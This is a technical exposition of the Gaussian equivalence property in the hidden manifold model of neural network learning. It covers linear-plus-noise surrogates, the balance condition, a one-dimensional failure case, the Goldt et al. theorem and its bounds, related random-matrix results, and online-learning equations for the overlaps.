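Matching the fourth moment does not prove that a variable is Gaussian. A variable that takes the values $-\sqrt3$, 0 and $\sqrt3$ with probabilities 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6 has variance 1 and fourth moment 3, like a standard Gaussian, and first differs in its sixth moment, which is 9 instead of 15. In the abstract, Goldt and colleagues described their result as a proof, but their appendix carries the calculation to fourth order and leaves the higher moments for "a future formal proof". They also derived that, to leading order, the average of a product of any even number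 of different inputs splits into pairs, so the pattern does extend to higher orders. They later proved a theorem with explicit error rates in the paper on generative models.

The latent vector need not be exactly Gaussian either. If its coordinates are independent, with mean zero and variance 1, then $u_i$ is a sum of $D$ independent terms and becomes Gaussian as $D$ grows. Bae and Jeong (2024), in *Gaussian Universality in Neural Network Dynamics with Generalized Structured Input Distributions*, drew the latent coordinates from mixtures of 2 to 16 Gaussians, with $D=500$ and $N=1{,}000$. Training departed from the Gaussian prediction, and the gap grew as the mixture components moved further apart. When they rescaled every latent coordinate to mean zero and variance 1, training moved back towards the prediction.

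### Replacing the inputs with a linear function plus noise

The formula for $Q$ has a simple interpretation. One can split the folding function into its linear part and a remainder,

$$f(u)=a+bu+g_\perp(u),$$

where $g_\perp$ collects all Hermite polynomials of degree two and higher. The remainder has mean zero, variance $h-a^2-b^2$ and no correlation with $u$. The remainders of two different coordinates have a covariance of order $1/D$ at most. When a student adds up $N$ inputs, these remainders behave like independent noise, even though each is a deterministic function of $u_i$.

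This suggests the Gaussian surrogate

$$\hat x_i=a+b\,u_i+\sqrt{h-a^2-b^2}\;z_i ,$$

with independent standard Gaussian numbers $z_i$. The surrogate inputs are jointly Gaussian with each other and with the latent vector, and they give the student's preactivations the same means and covariances $Q$ and $R$ as the original inputs do. If the property holds, replacing $x$ with $\hat x$ does not change the limiting test error.

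The variances match only with the square root, which the preprint of Goldt and colleagues omits. For the sign function, omitting it would give a noise variance of $0.363^2\approx0.13$ and a total variance of 0.77. The total should be 1 because the input is always 1 or −1. Gerace and colleagues give the correct coefficient.

| Folding function | $a$ | $b$ | $h$ | Noise variance $h-a^2-b^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
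| $u$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $\mathrm{sign}(u)$ | 0 | 0.798 | 1 | 0.363 |
| $\max(0,u)$ | 0.399 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.091 |
| $\mathrm{erf}(u)$ | 0 | 0.651 | 0.465 | 0.040 |
| $(u^2-1)/\sqrt2$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Gerace and colleagues tested the surrogate with a linear classifier that minimises the logistic loss on a fixed training set. They used the sign function, a latent dimension of 200 and three training samples per latent dimension. The training loss and test error agreed closely with the theoretical curves for both the original and surrogate inputs.

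Goldt and colleagues pointed out that all folding functions with the same $a$, $b$ and $h$ lead to the same learning curves. For example, $0.060u+0.246u^3$ has the same three coefficients as the sign function, to within rounding. The sign function produces inputs that are always 1 or −1, while the cubic produces a continuous range of values with occasional large outliers, so a histogram of a single input coordinate would easily distinguish the two data sets. In the limit, a small network with balanced weights still learns equally well from either.

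**An even function makes the surrogate independent of the latent vector.** In the last row of the table, $b=0$, so $R$ is zero whatever the student's weights are, and the surrogate is pure noise. The original input still determines every $|u_i|$, but a student with balanced weights cannot use this because its preactivations are independent of the teacher's in the limit. If the student and teacher each have one hidden unit, the activation is the error function, and $T=1$, such a student does best by outputting zero for every input. By the arcsine formula, its test error is then 1/6.

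**More inputs average out the noise.** The formulas for $Q$ and $R$ also show how well a student can see the teacher's preactivation through the noise. Let the feature matrix be random, let the teacher have one hidden unit with $T=1$, and give the student the weights $w_i=\frac1{\sqrt D}\sum_rF_{ir}\tilde w_r$, which are the teacher's weights mapped into the input space by $F$. For large $N$ this student has $W=1$, $L=(1+\delta)/\delta$ and $R=b/\sqrt\delta$. The correlation between the two preactivations is $R/\sqrt{QT}$, which works out as

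$$\left(1+\delta+\delta\,\frac{h-a^2-b^2}{b^2}\right)^{-1/2}.$$

For the sign function it is 0.99 at $\delta=0.01$, 0.93 at $\delta=0.1$ and 0.62 at $\delta=1$. At small $\delta$ the student has many noisy readings of each latent coordinate, and their errors average out. A student that also corrected for the correlations within $F$ would do somewhat better than one with these weights.

### The balance condition

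The derivation assumes that the student's weights have no strong systematic relation to the feature matrix. For any student units $k_1,\dots,k_p$ and any different latent coordinates $r_1,\dots,r_q$, with $p$ and $q$ at least 1, the balance condition demands that

$$\frac1{\sqrt N}\sum_{i=1}^N w_i^{k_1}\cdots w_i^{k_p}\,F_{ir_1}\cdots F_{ir_q}$$

stay of order one as $N$ grows. A sum of $N$ terms of order one with random signs has a size of about $\sqrt N$, so the condition holds when the products look like random signs. It fails when most of them have the same sign, because the sum then grows like $N$. The case $p=q=1$ is the simplest form, which concerns $S_r^k$.

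Neither the weights nor the feature matrix has to be random. Goldt and colleagues also applied the property to Hadamard matrices, which are deterministic and have entries 1 and −1 and orthogonal columns. They regarded this as an advantage over earlier results from random matrix theory, which require random features.

The condition covers products of several weights because a student can satisfy its simplest form and still have a preactivation that is far from Gaussian. Suppose $w_1=\sqrt N$ and all other weights are zero. Then $S_r=F_{1r}$, which is of order one as required, but $\lambda=x_1$, which takes only the values 1 and −1 for the sign function. This student violates the condition for $p=2$, where the sum is $\sqrt N F_{1r}$ and so is not of order one. In the fourth-moment calculation, the last row of the table no longer vanishes and contributes the entire result.

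Some violations, however, are harmless. A student that copies the first column of a random feature matrix has $S_1\approx\sqrt N$, which violates the simplest form of the condition. This adds the term $b\,c_1/\sqrt\delta$ to the preactivation, which remains Gaussian because $c_1$ is Gaussian. The condition is therefore stricter than necessary.

Trained weights may not satisfy the balance condition, because training builds them out of inputs, which depend on $F$. In online learning, where each sample is new, the Gaussian equivalence property applies at every step as long as the weights stay balanced. Gerace and colleagues, who studied training on a fixed data set, assumed that the condition holds for the weights that minimise the loss, and justified this by the agreement between their formula and simulations. Training can violate the condition when the network learns features. *How Data Mixing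 Shapes In-Context Learning* (2025) addresses this for a transformer by conditioning on the strongly aligned directions and approximating only the rest as Gaussian.

### A case that fails: one latent dimension

The simplest failure has $D=1$ and $f=\mathrm{sign}$. The normalisation forces every entry of $F$, now a single column, to be 1 or −1. The latent vector is one Gaussian number $c$, so $u_i=F_ic$ and $x_i=F_i\,\mathrm{sign}(c)$. The whole data set consists of two points, $F$ and $-F$. The preactivation is

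$$\lambda=\mathrm{sign}(c)\,S,\qquad S=\frac1{\sqrt N}\sum_{i=1}^Nw_iF_i .$$

It equals $S$ or $-S$ with equal probability, however large $N$ is. Its kurtosis, the fourth moment divided by the square of the variance, is 1, the lowest value possible for any distribution. A Gaussian has kurtosis 3.

Random weights satisfy the balance condition here, since $S$ is of order one, but the coordinates are not weakly correlated. Any two of them have $U_{ij}=1$ or $-1$, so an expansion in small correlations is not valid. The variance formula also fails. With $W=1$ and $S=0.5$, it gives 0.52, while the true variance is 0.25. The failure also requires folding, because with $f(u)=u$ the preactivation would be $Sc$, which is exactly Gaussian.

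In the paper on generative models, Goldt and colleagues recall a classical criterion that locates the problem. If the student's weights are independent standard Gaussian numbers and the inputs have mean zero, the preactivation becomes Gaussian under two conditions, which are both necessary:

- The squared length $|x|^2/N$ must concentrate around its mean.
- The covariance matrix of the inputs must satisfy $\|\mathrm{Cov}(x)\|_F/N\to0$, where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

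Independent Gaussian coordinates multiplied by a common random factor of 1 or 3 violate the first condition, because $|x|^2/N$ is close to either 1 or 9. The case $D=1$ satisfies the first condition exactly, since every $x_i^2$ is 1, but violates the second, since all $N^2$ entries of the covariance matrix are 1 or −1 and the ratio is 1 at every $N$.

The second condition also shows what changes as $D$ grows. For the sign function and Gaussian weights, the fourth moment averaged over students, divided by the average of the squared variance, is

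$$\frac{3}{1+2\kappa},$$

where $\kappa=\|\mathrm{Cov}(x)\|_F^2/N^2$ is the mean squared covariance between inputs. The following values are for a random feature matrix with normalised rows and $N$ much larger than $D$.

| $D$ | $\kappa$ | Average kurtosis in this sense |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.333 | 1.80 |
| 10 | 0.045 | 2.75 |
| 100 | 0.004 | 2.98 |

The gap to the Gaussian value shrinks roughly as $2.4/D$. The first experiments with the model used a latent dimension of $D=10$, where the preactivation of a typical random student is already fairly close to Gaussian. Increasing $N$ at this $D$ would not bring it any closer.

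## The Gaussian equivalence theorem and its conditions

The fourth-moment calculation does not show whether the whole distribution becomes Gaussian, or how close to Gaussian it is at finite $N$. Goldt and colleagues addressed both questions in the paper on generative models (preprint 2020, conference proceedings 2022). Their Gaussian equivalence theorem bounds the distance between the joint distribution of the preactivations and the Gaussian distribution with the same means and covariances. Up to a constant factor, the bound is an explicit formula in the feature matrix, the folding function and the weights.

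### What the theorem assumes

The theorem covers inputs of the form $x_i=f(u_i)$, as in the hidden manifold model, under these assumptions:

- The squares in each row of $F$ sum to $D$, which is the normalisation already in use.
- The folding function has three derivatives, and the averages of $f(u)^4$, $f'(u)^2$ and $f''(u)^2$ over a standard Gaussian $u$ are finite.
- Every student weight stays bounded as $N$ grows. This excludes the student that puts a weight of $\sqrt N$ on a single input.

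The theorem also covers Lipschitz functions, whose slope never exceeds some fixed value, but with slower convergence. These include the rectified linear unit but not the sign function, which jumps at zero. Goldt and colleagues nevertheless describe their simulations with the sign function as a setting where the theorem applies.

For random feature matrices, we can fill this gap by replacing $\mathrm{sign}(u)$ with $\mathrm{erf}(\kappa u)$, which is smooth for any fixed $\kappa$. If $\varepsilon$ is the mean squared difference between the two functions, the replacement changes a preactivation by a random amount with variance at most $\lambda\varepsilon|w|^2/N$, where $\lambda \approx (1+1/\sqrt\delta)^2$ is the largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix $U$. A large enough $\kappa$ makes this bound as small as we like at every $N$. The preactivations therefore still become Gaussian, but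 the argument gives no rate of convergence.

### Measuring the distance from a Gaussian

For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ of a single number, Goldt and colleagues use

$$d(P,Q)=\sup_\varphi\big|\mathbb{E}_P[\varphi]-\mathbb{E}_Q[\varphi]\big|,$$

where $\varphi$ runs over all functions whose second and third derivatives lie between −1 and 1. Two Gaussians with the same mean and variances $v_1$ and $v_2$ are $|v_1-v_2|/2$ apart. Two distributions with mean zero and variance 1 are never more than 1 apart.

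Gaussian equivalence fails with one latent dimension, where the preactivation $\lambda$ is $S$ or $-S$. For $S=1$, the average of $\cos\lambda$ is 0.540, compared with 0.607 for a standard Gaussian. The distance is therefore at least 0.066, however large $N$ is.

For several preactivations, the maximum-sliced distance $d_{\mathrm{MS}}$ is the largest value of $d$ over all weighted combinations of them whose squared coefficients sum to at most 1. If $d_{\mathrm{MS}}$ tends to zero, the distributions converge and so do their second moments. Convergence in distribution alone would not determine the limiting test error, because the squared error of a student with rectified linear units grows quadratically with its preactivations.

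### The bound

Let $\tilde U$ be the correlation matrix $U$ with zeros on its diagonal, and let $\circ$ denote multiplication entry by entry. The theorem uses two $N\times N$ matrices:

$$M_1=\frac1{\sqrt N}\Big(\hat f(1)^2\,\tilde U^2+\hat f(2)^2\,\tilde U^2\circ U\Big),\qquad M_2=\hat f(2)^2\,(\tilde U\circ\tilde U)^2+\hat f(3)^2\,(\tilde U\circ\tilde U)^2\circ U .$$

For one student unit with weights $w$ and one teacher unit with preactivation $\nu$, the bound is

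$$d_{\mathrm{MS}}(P,\hat P)\le C\left(\frac{w\cdot M_1w}{N}+\sqrt{\frac{w\cdot M_2w}{N}}+\frac1{\sqrt N}\sum_{i=1}^N\mathbb{E}[u_i\nu]^2+\frac{1+\sum_{i\ne j}U_{ij}^4}{\sqrt N}\right).$$

Here $P$ is the true distribution of $(\lambda,\nu)$ and $\hat P$ is the Gaussian with the same means and covariances. The constant $C$ depends on the folding function and the largest student weight, and the theorem does not give its value. With more units, the terms that contain weights become maxima over combinations of units.

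The table describes each term and gives its size, without $C$, for $f(u)=\mathrm{erf}(u)$, a random feature matrix, random weights of variance 1, $N=8{,}000$ and $D=800$.

| Term | What makes it large | Size |
|---|---|---|
| $w\cdot M_1w/N$ | many coordinates $u_i$ are correlated with the rest of the student's weighted sum | 0.05 |
| $\sqrt{w\cdot M_2w/N}$ | the rest of the sum depends on single coordinates $u_i$ in a curved way | 0.03 |
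| $\sum_i\mathbb{E}[u_i\nu]^2/\sqrt N$ | many coordinates $u_i$ are correlated with the teacher's preactivation | 0.11 |
| $(1+\sum_{i\ne j}U_{ij}^4)/\sqrt N$ | too many pairs of coordinates are strongly correlated | 3.4 |

Unless $C$ is small, the bound gives no information at this size, because the correlation term alone exceeds the largest possible distance between variables of variance 1. Simulations with these dimensions nevertheless agree well with the Gaussian theory, so the bound is loose. At $\delta=0.1$, the correlation term falls to 0.1 only when $N$ exceeds nine million. The bound therefore establishes the Gaussian limit but does not guarantee that the theory is accurate for a network of practical size.

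The correlation term has the advantage of tolerating a few strongly correlated inputs. A group of $m$ identical inputs adds about $m^2$ to the sum of fourth powers, and the sum must grow more slowly than $\sqrt N$, so the group must be much smaller than $N^{1/4}$, which is 10 for $N=10{,}000$. Goldt and colleagues point out that earlier results required either random features or a strict limit on the largest correlation, and neither suits a matrix that a generator has learned from data.

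### How the proof produces these terms

The proof replaces the inputs $x_i$ one at a time with surrogates $\hat x_i=a+bu_i+\text{noise}$. Each surrogate has the same mean, variance and covariance with $u_i$ as the input it replaces. A replacement therefore introduces little error if the rest of the weighted sum is nearly linear in $u_i$ with a small slope.

To make this precise, hold everything independent of $u_i$ fixed and write the rest of the sum as a function $g(u_i)$. One swap then changes the average of a test function by at most a constant times

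$$\frac1{\sqrt N}\left(\mathbb{E}[g'(u_i)^2]+\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[g''(u_i)^2]}+\frac1N\right).$$

The sum of the slopes $g'$ over all inputs gives the term with $M_1$, and the sum of the curvatures $g''$ gives the term with $M_2$. For random weights, everything in the brackets is of order $1/N$. Each of the $N$ swaps then adds an error of about $N^{-3/2}$, so the total error is of order $1/\sqrt N$.

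This is also the classical rate for independent variables. If the rows of $F$ are orthogonal, which requires $D\ge N$, then $\tilde U$, $M_1$ and $M_2$ all vanish, and the theorem reduces to a version of the Berry–Esseen theorem, the standard error estimate for sums of independent terms.

### Two examples

If the entries of $F$ are independent and have tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, the largest eigenvalue of $M_1$ is of order $1/\sqrt N$. If the folding function is odd, then $\hat f(2)=0$ and the eigenvalues of $M_2$ are of order $1/N$. The distance is then of order $1/\sqrt N$ for every student with bounded weights, including weights chosen after inspecting $F$. The student that copies a column of $F$ violates the balance condition, but the theorem covers it if the entries of $F$ are 1 and −1.

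If $\hat f(2)$ is not zero, $M_2$ also has one eigenvalue that does not shrink. For large $N$ it is $\hat f(2)^2/\delta^2$, or about 8 for the rectified linear unit at $\delta=0.1$. Its eigenvector has all entries equal, so the theorem then guarantees a Gaussian limit only for students whose weights nearly cancel when summed.

**Equal small correlations.** Suppose $D\ge N$ and every pair of coordinates has the same correlation $s/\sqrt N$, as if one weak common factor affected every pixel. The vector with equal entries is then an eigenvector of both $M_1$ and $M_2$, with an eigenvalue of order $\sqrt N$ for $M_1$ and of order one for $M_2$. All other eigenvalues vanish as $N$ grows. Here too, the student's weights have to nearly cancel.

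Goldt and colleagues require $\frac1{\sqrt N}|\sum_iw_i|$ to be of order $1/N$ in both examples, but a much weaker condition is enough for their bound. In the first example, the term with $M_2$ is about $\hat f(2)\,|\sum_iw_i|/(\delta N)$, which is of order $1/\sqrt N$ when $\sum_iw_i$ is of order $\sqrt N$. The second example leads to the same condition. Independent random weights of mean zero meet this weaker condition but not the stricter one.

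An appendix of the paper varies the size of a common correlation by giving the entries of $F$ a mean $\mu$, so that two coordinates have a correlation of about $\mu^2$. When $D$ is much larger than $N$, all eigenvalues of $M_1$ and $M_2$ except the largest vanish if $\mu$ shrinks faster than $N^{-1/8}$. The sum of fourth powers is about $N^2\mu^8$ and must stay well below $\sqrt N$, which gives the stricter condition that $\mu$ shrink faster than $N^{-3/16}$.

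### Why the rectified linear unit needs more care

The rectified linear unit is $u/2+|u|/2$, and its even part is the reason why $\hat f(2)$ is not zero. As the derivation of the covariances showed, the formula for $Q$ then fails for a student with all weights equal to 1. For such a student and a random Gaussian feature matrix, expanding the covariance of each pair of inputs in Hermite coefficients gives the exact variance

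$$\mathrm{Var}(\lambda)=\sum_{k\ge1}\hat f(k)^2\,\frac1N\sum_{i,j}U_{ij}^k .$$

The terms with $i=j$ contribute $\hat f(k)^2$ for each $k$, and these add up to $h-a^2$. For $i\neq j$, the odd powers of $U_{ij}$ average to zero and the fourth power to only about $3/D^2$, so the quadratic term alone survives as $N$ grows. Therefore

$$\mathrm{Var}(\lambda)\approx h-a^2+\frac{\hat f(2)^2}{\delta}.$$

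The three-coefficient formula for $Q$ gives only $h-a^2$. For the rectified linear unit the comparison is:

| $\delta$ | Three-coefficient formula | Missing term | Actual variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| 0.1 | 0.34 | 0.80 | 1.14 |
| 0.01 | 0.34 | 7.96 | 8.30 |

If the weights have average $\bar w$ instead of 1, the missing term is $\hat f(2)^2\bar w^2/\delta$. For random weights with mean zero and variance 1, $\bar w^2$ is about $1/N$, so the term vanishes as $N$ grows.

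The theorem gives no guarantee for the student with equal weights, since the term with $M_2$ stays at 2.8 for all large $N$ when $\delta=0.1$. The student's preactivation still becomes Gaussian, as noted earlier, so the theorem's conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Only the covariance formula needs correcting, by adding $\hat f(2)^2\,\bar w^k\bar w^\ell/\delta$ to $Q^{k\ell}$.

### Older results on random projections

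Statisticians had long known that weighted sums of high-dimensional data tend to look Gaussian. In *Asymptotics of Graphical Projection Pursuit* (1984), Diaconis and Freedman proved that most projections are approximately Gaussian under suitable conditions. *Quantitative asymptotics of graphical projection pursuit* (2008) gave error estimates for projections of a finite set of fixed data points onto a random direction.

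More generally, the typical projection is a mixture of Gaussians of different widths, as when all coordinates share a random factor of 1 or 3. Dümbgen and Zerial (2011), in *On Low-Dimensional Projections of High-Dimensional Distributions*, showed that the conditions of Diaconis and Freedman are necessary and sufficient for typical projections to behave this way. The mixture reduces to a single Gaussian when $|x|^2/N$ concentrates around its mean.

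These theorems hold for most directions, but a student's trained weights are not random directions. They depend on $F$ and on the teacher, so they could be among the exceptions. Goldt and colleagues instead give a test that applies to the specific weights.

### Older results on random matrices

Another line of work found the same linear-plus-noise structure in the eigenvalues of large matrices. El Karoui (2010), in *The spectrum of kernel random matrices*, studied the matrix with entries $\kappa(X_i\cdot X_j/p)$, where $\kappa$ is a smooth function and the $X_i$ are $n$ data points in $p$ dimensions, with $n$ and $p$ comparable. In spectral norm, this matrix approaches the sum of a constant matrix, a multiple of the matrix of inner products and a multiple of the identity.

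The theorem bears directly on the hidden manifold model. By the Hermite expansion, $\mathbb{E}[x_ix_j]=\kappa(U_{ij})$ with $\kappa(t)=\sum_k\hat f(k)^2t^k$, so the rows of $F$ play the part of the data points. If $\kappa$ is smooth enough, El Karoui's formula becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[x_ix_j]\approx a^2+\frac{\hat f(2)^2}{D}+b^2U_{ij}+(h-a^2-b^2)\,\mathbf 1_{i=j}.$$

This is the covariance of the Gaussian surrogate plus the term $\hat f(2)^2/D$, which produces the extra variance in the table above. Because the approximation holds in spectral norm, the corrected formula is accurate for every student whose weight vector has squared length of order $N$.

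In El Karoui's setting, the function acts on small inner products away from the diagonal, so its linear part dominates there. Cheng and Singer (2012), in *The Spectrum of Random Inner-product Kernel Matrices*, rescaled the inner products to order one and allowed discontinuous functions. In their setting, the limiting eigenvalue distribution depends on the function only through its variance and linear coefficient. A purely linear function gives the Marchenko–Pastur distribution, the standard limit for sample covariance matrices. Each higher Hermite polynomial gives a semicircle, the limit for a symmetric matrix of independent noise.

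*Nonlinear random matrix theory for deep learning* (2017) came closest to the hidden manifold model. Pennington and Worah multiplied a Gaussian data matrix by a Gaussian weight matrix and applied a function of mean zero to every entry. The eigenvalues of the resulting covariance matrix depend on the function only through $h$ and $b^2$. If $b=0$, they follow the Marchenko–Pastur distribution, as they would for pure noise. This matches the surrogate for an even function.

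The test error of a student with a nonlinear activation depends on the distribution of its preactivations, and none of these eigenvalue results implies that a preactivation is Gaussian. The Gaussian equivalence theorem concerns a few weighted sums and does not determine the eigenvalues of a matrix built from many samples. Goldt and colleagues knew of no implication in either direction between the theorem and the eigenvalue results.

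### The deep Gaussian equivalence conjecture

The theorem covers single-layer generators whose weights satisfy its conditions. Goldt and colleagues conjectured that the property extends to generators of any depth and to trained weights. They assume that the teacher's weights are independent random numbers, that the covariance of the student's inputs satisfies "some weak correlation property", and that the student learns either online or by empirical risk minimisation, choosing the weights with the lowest average loss on a fixed training set. The preactivations should then become jointly Gaussian as $N$, $D$ and $P$ grow in proportion, with $K$ and $M$ fixed. Because they do not specify the correlation property, a single counterexample cannot refute the conjecture.

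For one-layer generators with a random feature matrix and a smooth odd folding function, the theorem implies that the preactivations on test samples become Gaussian if the trained weights stay bounded. The theorem applies to trained weights because test samples are independent of them, however training chose them. A complete theory also has to show that the weights stay bounded and predict their overlaps.

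The overlaps are harder to predict when a model is trained on a fixed set, because the weights depend on the training samples. Dhifallah and Lu therefore conjectured a stronger, uniform version of the equivalence in *A Precise Performance Analysis of Learning with Random Features* (2020). In *Universality Laws for High-Dimensional Learning with Random Features* (2020), Hu and Lu gave an alternative proof of Gaussian equivalence for odd functions. The equivalence of the test error has now been proved for linear models trained on random features.

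**Deep random networks.** Schröder, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Deterministic equivalent and error universality of deep random features learning*, studied networks with several random, frozen layers and a trained last layer. In effect, the frozen layers are a deep random generator. The authors used a recursion that applies the linear-plus-noise formula layer by layer. For activations with mean zero and preactivations of variance 1, it is

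$$\Omega_{\ell+1}\approx\frac{b^2}{D_\ell}F_{\ell+1}\Omega_\ell F_{\ell+1}^\top+(h-b^2)\,I,$$

where $\Omega_\ell$ is the covariance of the outputs of layer $\ell$ and $D_\ell$ is its width. The network behaves like a linear one that adds fresh noise at every layer. For the rectified linear unit, shifted and scaled to mean zero and variance 1, $b^2$ is about 0.73. The share of a unit's variance that is linear in the latent vector is then 73% after one layer, 54% after two and 21% after five.

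Schröder and colleagues proved the Gaussian formula for the test error of ridge regression (squared loss with a penalty on large weights), but only when the teacher shares the student's frozen layers. In the hidden manifold model the teacher acts on the latent vector instead, so that case falls under their more general conjecture for arbitrary teachers and convex losses, which they supported with simulations. *Precise Asymptotic Analysis of Deep Random Feature Models* (2023) proves universality for deep random features by deriving it from a theorem about a single layer.

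Two other results have similar names but differ from the Gaussian equivalence theorem. In *Information-theoretic reduction of deep neural networks to linear models*, Camilli and Tieplova (2025) proved a "deep Gaussian equivalence principle" that other researchers had conjectured. It shows that a network with all layers trained by optimal Bayesian learning, from a teacher with the same architecture, learns no better than a generalised linear model when the number of samples is proportional to the width. *Gaussian equivalence for CNN with non-Gaussian weights* (2026) shows that, for fixed inputs, the outputs of a convolutional network with random weights become Gaussian as the number of channels grows. In the hidden manifold model, by contrast, the weights are fixed and the inputs are random.

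These proofs for deep networks all assume random weights or optimal Bayesian learning. For a deep generator trained on images, the main target of the conjecture, the evidence is numerical.

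## Online learning: equations for the test error at every step

For fixed weights, the Gaussian equivalence property implies that a student's test error depends only on the covariances $Q$, $R$ and $T$. Training changes the weights, so predicting a learning curve also requires equations for how $Q$ and $R$ change. Such equations exist for online learning because the property applies to each new sample. Goldt and colleagues derived them in the 2020 paper that introduced the model. They assumed that the folding function has mean zero ($a=0$), which shortens the formulas without changing the argument.

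### From one gradient step to a differential equation

The overlap $W^{k\ell}=w^k\!\cdot w^\ell/N$ is the easiest to follow. One step changes $w^k$ by $-\frac{\eta}{\sqrt N}v^k\Delta\,g'(\lambda^k)\,x$, where $\Delta$ is the student's output minus the label. In the new value of $W^{k\ell}$, the product $w^\ell\!\cdot x/\sqrt N$ is just the preactivation $\lambda^\ell$, and $|x|^2/N$ is close to $h$. The change in $W^{k\ell}$ is therefore

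$$\frac1N\Big[-\eta v^k\Delta g'(\lambda^k)\lambda^\ell-\eta v^\ell\Delta g'(\lambda^\ell)\lambda^k+\eta^2h\,v^kv^\ell\Delta^2g'(\lambda^k)g'(\lambda^\ell)\Big].$$

The input now appears only through the preactivations of student and teacher. The expected change and its random fluctuation are both of order $1/N$. Over $N$ steps the expected changes add up to something of order one, while the fluctuations partly cancel and add up to about $1/\sqrt N$, or 0.01 at $N=10{,}000$. If $t$ is the number of steps divided by $N$, the limit is a deterministic equation:

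$$\frac{dW^{k\ell}}{dt}=-\eta v^k\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta g'(\lambda^k)\lambda^\ell]-\eta v^\ell\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta g'(\lambda^\ell)\lambda^k]+\eta^2h\,v^kv^\ell\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta^2g'(\lambda^k)g'(\lambda^\ell)].$$

By Gaussian equivalence, the averages on the right depend only on $Q$, $R$, $T$ and the second-layer weights. Each average involves at most four preactivations and has a closed form when the activation function is $\mathrm{erf}(z/\sqrt2)$.

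The second-layer weights obey $dv^k/dt=-\eta\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta g(\lambda^k)]$. Goldt and colleagues use a learning rate $N$ times smaller for these weights, so that both layers change at the same pace.

### Why the overlaps have to be resolved by eigenvalue

These two equations are not enough, because $Q$ also contains the overlap $L$ of the student's weights after projection into the latent space, and $R$ depends on the same projected weights $S^k$. On average, one step changes $S^k$ by $-\frac{\eta}{\sqrt N}v^k\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta g'(\lambda^k)\beta]$, where $\beta=F^\top x/\sqrt N$ has $D$ components.

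Each $\beta_r$ is the preactivation of an imaginary student unit whose weights copy column $r$ of the feature matrix. Such a unit violates the balance condition, though harmlessly for random features, and Goldt and colleagues treat $\beta_r$ as jointly Gaussian with the other preactivations. The average is then a weighted sum of the covariances of $\beta$ with each $\lambda^j$ and each $\nu^n$. With $\Omega=F^\top F/N$ and the noise variance $\zeta=h-b^2$, these covariances are

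$$\mathbb{E}[\lambda^j\beta]=\frac{1}{\delta\sqrt N}\big(\zeta\delta\,S^j+b^2\,\Omega S^j\big),\qquad \mathbb{E}[\nu^n\beta]=\frac{b}{\delta\sqrt N}\,\Omega\tilde w^n .$$

The product $\Omega S^j$ prevents the equations from closing. The equation for $R^{km}$, which contains $S^k\!\cdot\tilde w^m$, requires $\tilde w^m\!\cdot\Omega S^j$. The equation for that quantity requires $\tilde w^m\!\cdot\Omega^2S^j$, and so on without end. Yoshida and Okada found the same infinite chain of equations in their model with Gaussian inputs.

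Changing the basis removes the problem. Along an eigenvector of $\Omega$ with eigenvalue $\rho$, multiplying by $\Omega$ is the same as multiplying by the number $\rho$. Goldt and colleagues therefore replace the single overlap between $S^k$ and $\tilde w^m$ by a function $r^{km}(\rho,t)$, the average product of their components along eigenvectors with eigenvalue near $\rho$. A second function $\sigma^{k\ell}(\rho,t)$ does the same for $S^k$ and $S^\ell$. The original overlaps are averages of these functions over the density $p(\rho)$ of the eigenvalues:

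$$R^{km}=b\int p(\rho)\,r^{km}(\rho,t)\,d\rho,\qquad L^{k\ell}=\int p(\rho)\,\sigma^{k\ell}(\rho,t)\,d\rho .$$

If the entries of $F$ are independent random numbers and $\delta\le1$, $p$ is the Marchenko–Pastur distribution

$$p(\rho)=\frac{\sqrt{(\rho_+-\rho)(\rho-\rho_-)}}{2\pi\delta\rho},\qquad \rho_\pm=(1\pm\sqrt\delta)^2 .$$

The eigenvalues average 1. They lie between 0.81 and 1.21 at $\delta=0.01$, and between 0 and 4 at $\delta=1$.

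### The closed system

For a teacher with independent random weights, the equation for $r^{km}$ is

$$\frac{\partial r^{km}(\rho)}{\partial t}=-\frac{\eta}{\delta}v^k\Big[\gamma(\rho)\sum_{j}A^{kj}r^{jm}(\rho)-b\rho\sum_{n}B^{kn}T^{nm}\Big],\qquad \gamma(\rho)=\zeta\delta+b^2\rho .$$

The coefficients are Gaussian averages, $A^{kj}=\mathbb{E}\big[\partial(\Delta g'(\lambda^k))/\partial\lambda^j\big]$ and $B^{kn}=\tilde v^n\,\mathbb{E}[g'(\lambda^k)g'(\nu^n)]$. Goldt and colleagues give a longer version, which reduces to this one after Gaussian integration by parts. The $B$ term moves the student towards the teacher, and the $A$ term limits how far it moves. The coefficients are the same for every $\rho$, so the equations for different eigenvalues are coupled only through the overall values of $Q$ and $R$.

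The equation for $\sigma^{k\ell}$ has the same two kinds of term for each index. It also has a term proportional to $\eta^2$, which comes from the randomness of single samples and is always positive for $k=\ell$. This equation and those for $W$ and $v$ form a closed system. To get a learning curve, one integrates the system from the initial weights and inserts $Q$, $R$ and $v$ into the formula for the test error.

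For $K=M=2$ the unknowns are four functions $r^{km}$, three functions $\sigma^{k\ell}$, three overlaps $W^{k\ell}$ and two weights $v^k$. On a grid of 100 eigenvalues, the unknowns amount to 705 numbers, compared with 20,000 first-layer weights at $N=10{,}000$.

In the paper on generative models, Goldt and colleagues gave a shorter version of these equations that holds for any generator to which Gaussian equivalence applies. The equations depend on the generator only through the covariances $\mathbb{E}[x_ix_j]$ and $\mathbb{E}[x_ic_r]$, which can be estimated from samples. This version decomposes $Q$ itself over the eigenvalues of the input covariance, so $W$ and $L$ no longer need separate equations.

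### A linear student and teacher

With one unit on each side, $g(z)=z$, both second-layer weights fixed at 1 and $T=1$, the equations can be solved by hand. Here $\Delta=\lambda-\nu$, both coefficients $A$ and $B$ equal 1, and the equation becomes

$$\frac{\partial r(\rho)}{\partial t}=-\frac\eta\delta\big[\gamma(\rho)\,r(\rho)-b\rho\big].$$

A student that starts from zero weights has

$$r(\rho,t)=\frac{b\rho}{\gamma(\rho)}\Big(1-e^{-\eta\gamma(\rho)t/\delta}\Big).$$

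Each mode (a group of latent directions with the same $\rho$) relaxes independently of the others at rate $\eta\gamma(\rho)/\delta$. This rate is proportional to $\zeta\delta+b^2\rho$, so directions with large eigenvalues are learned first.

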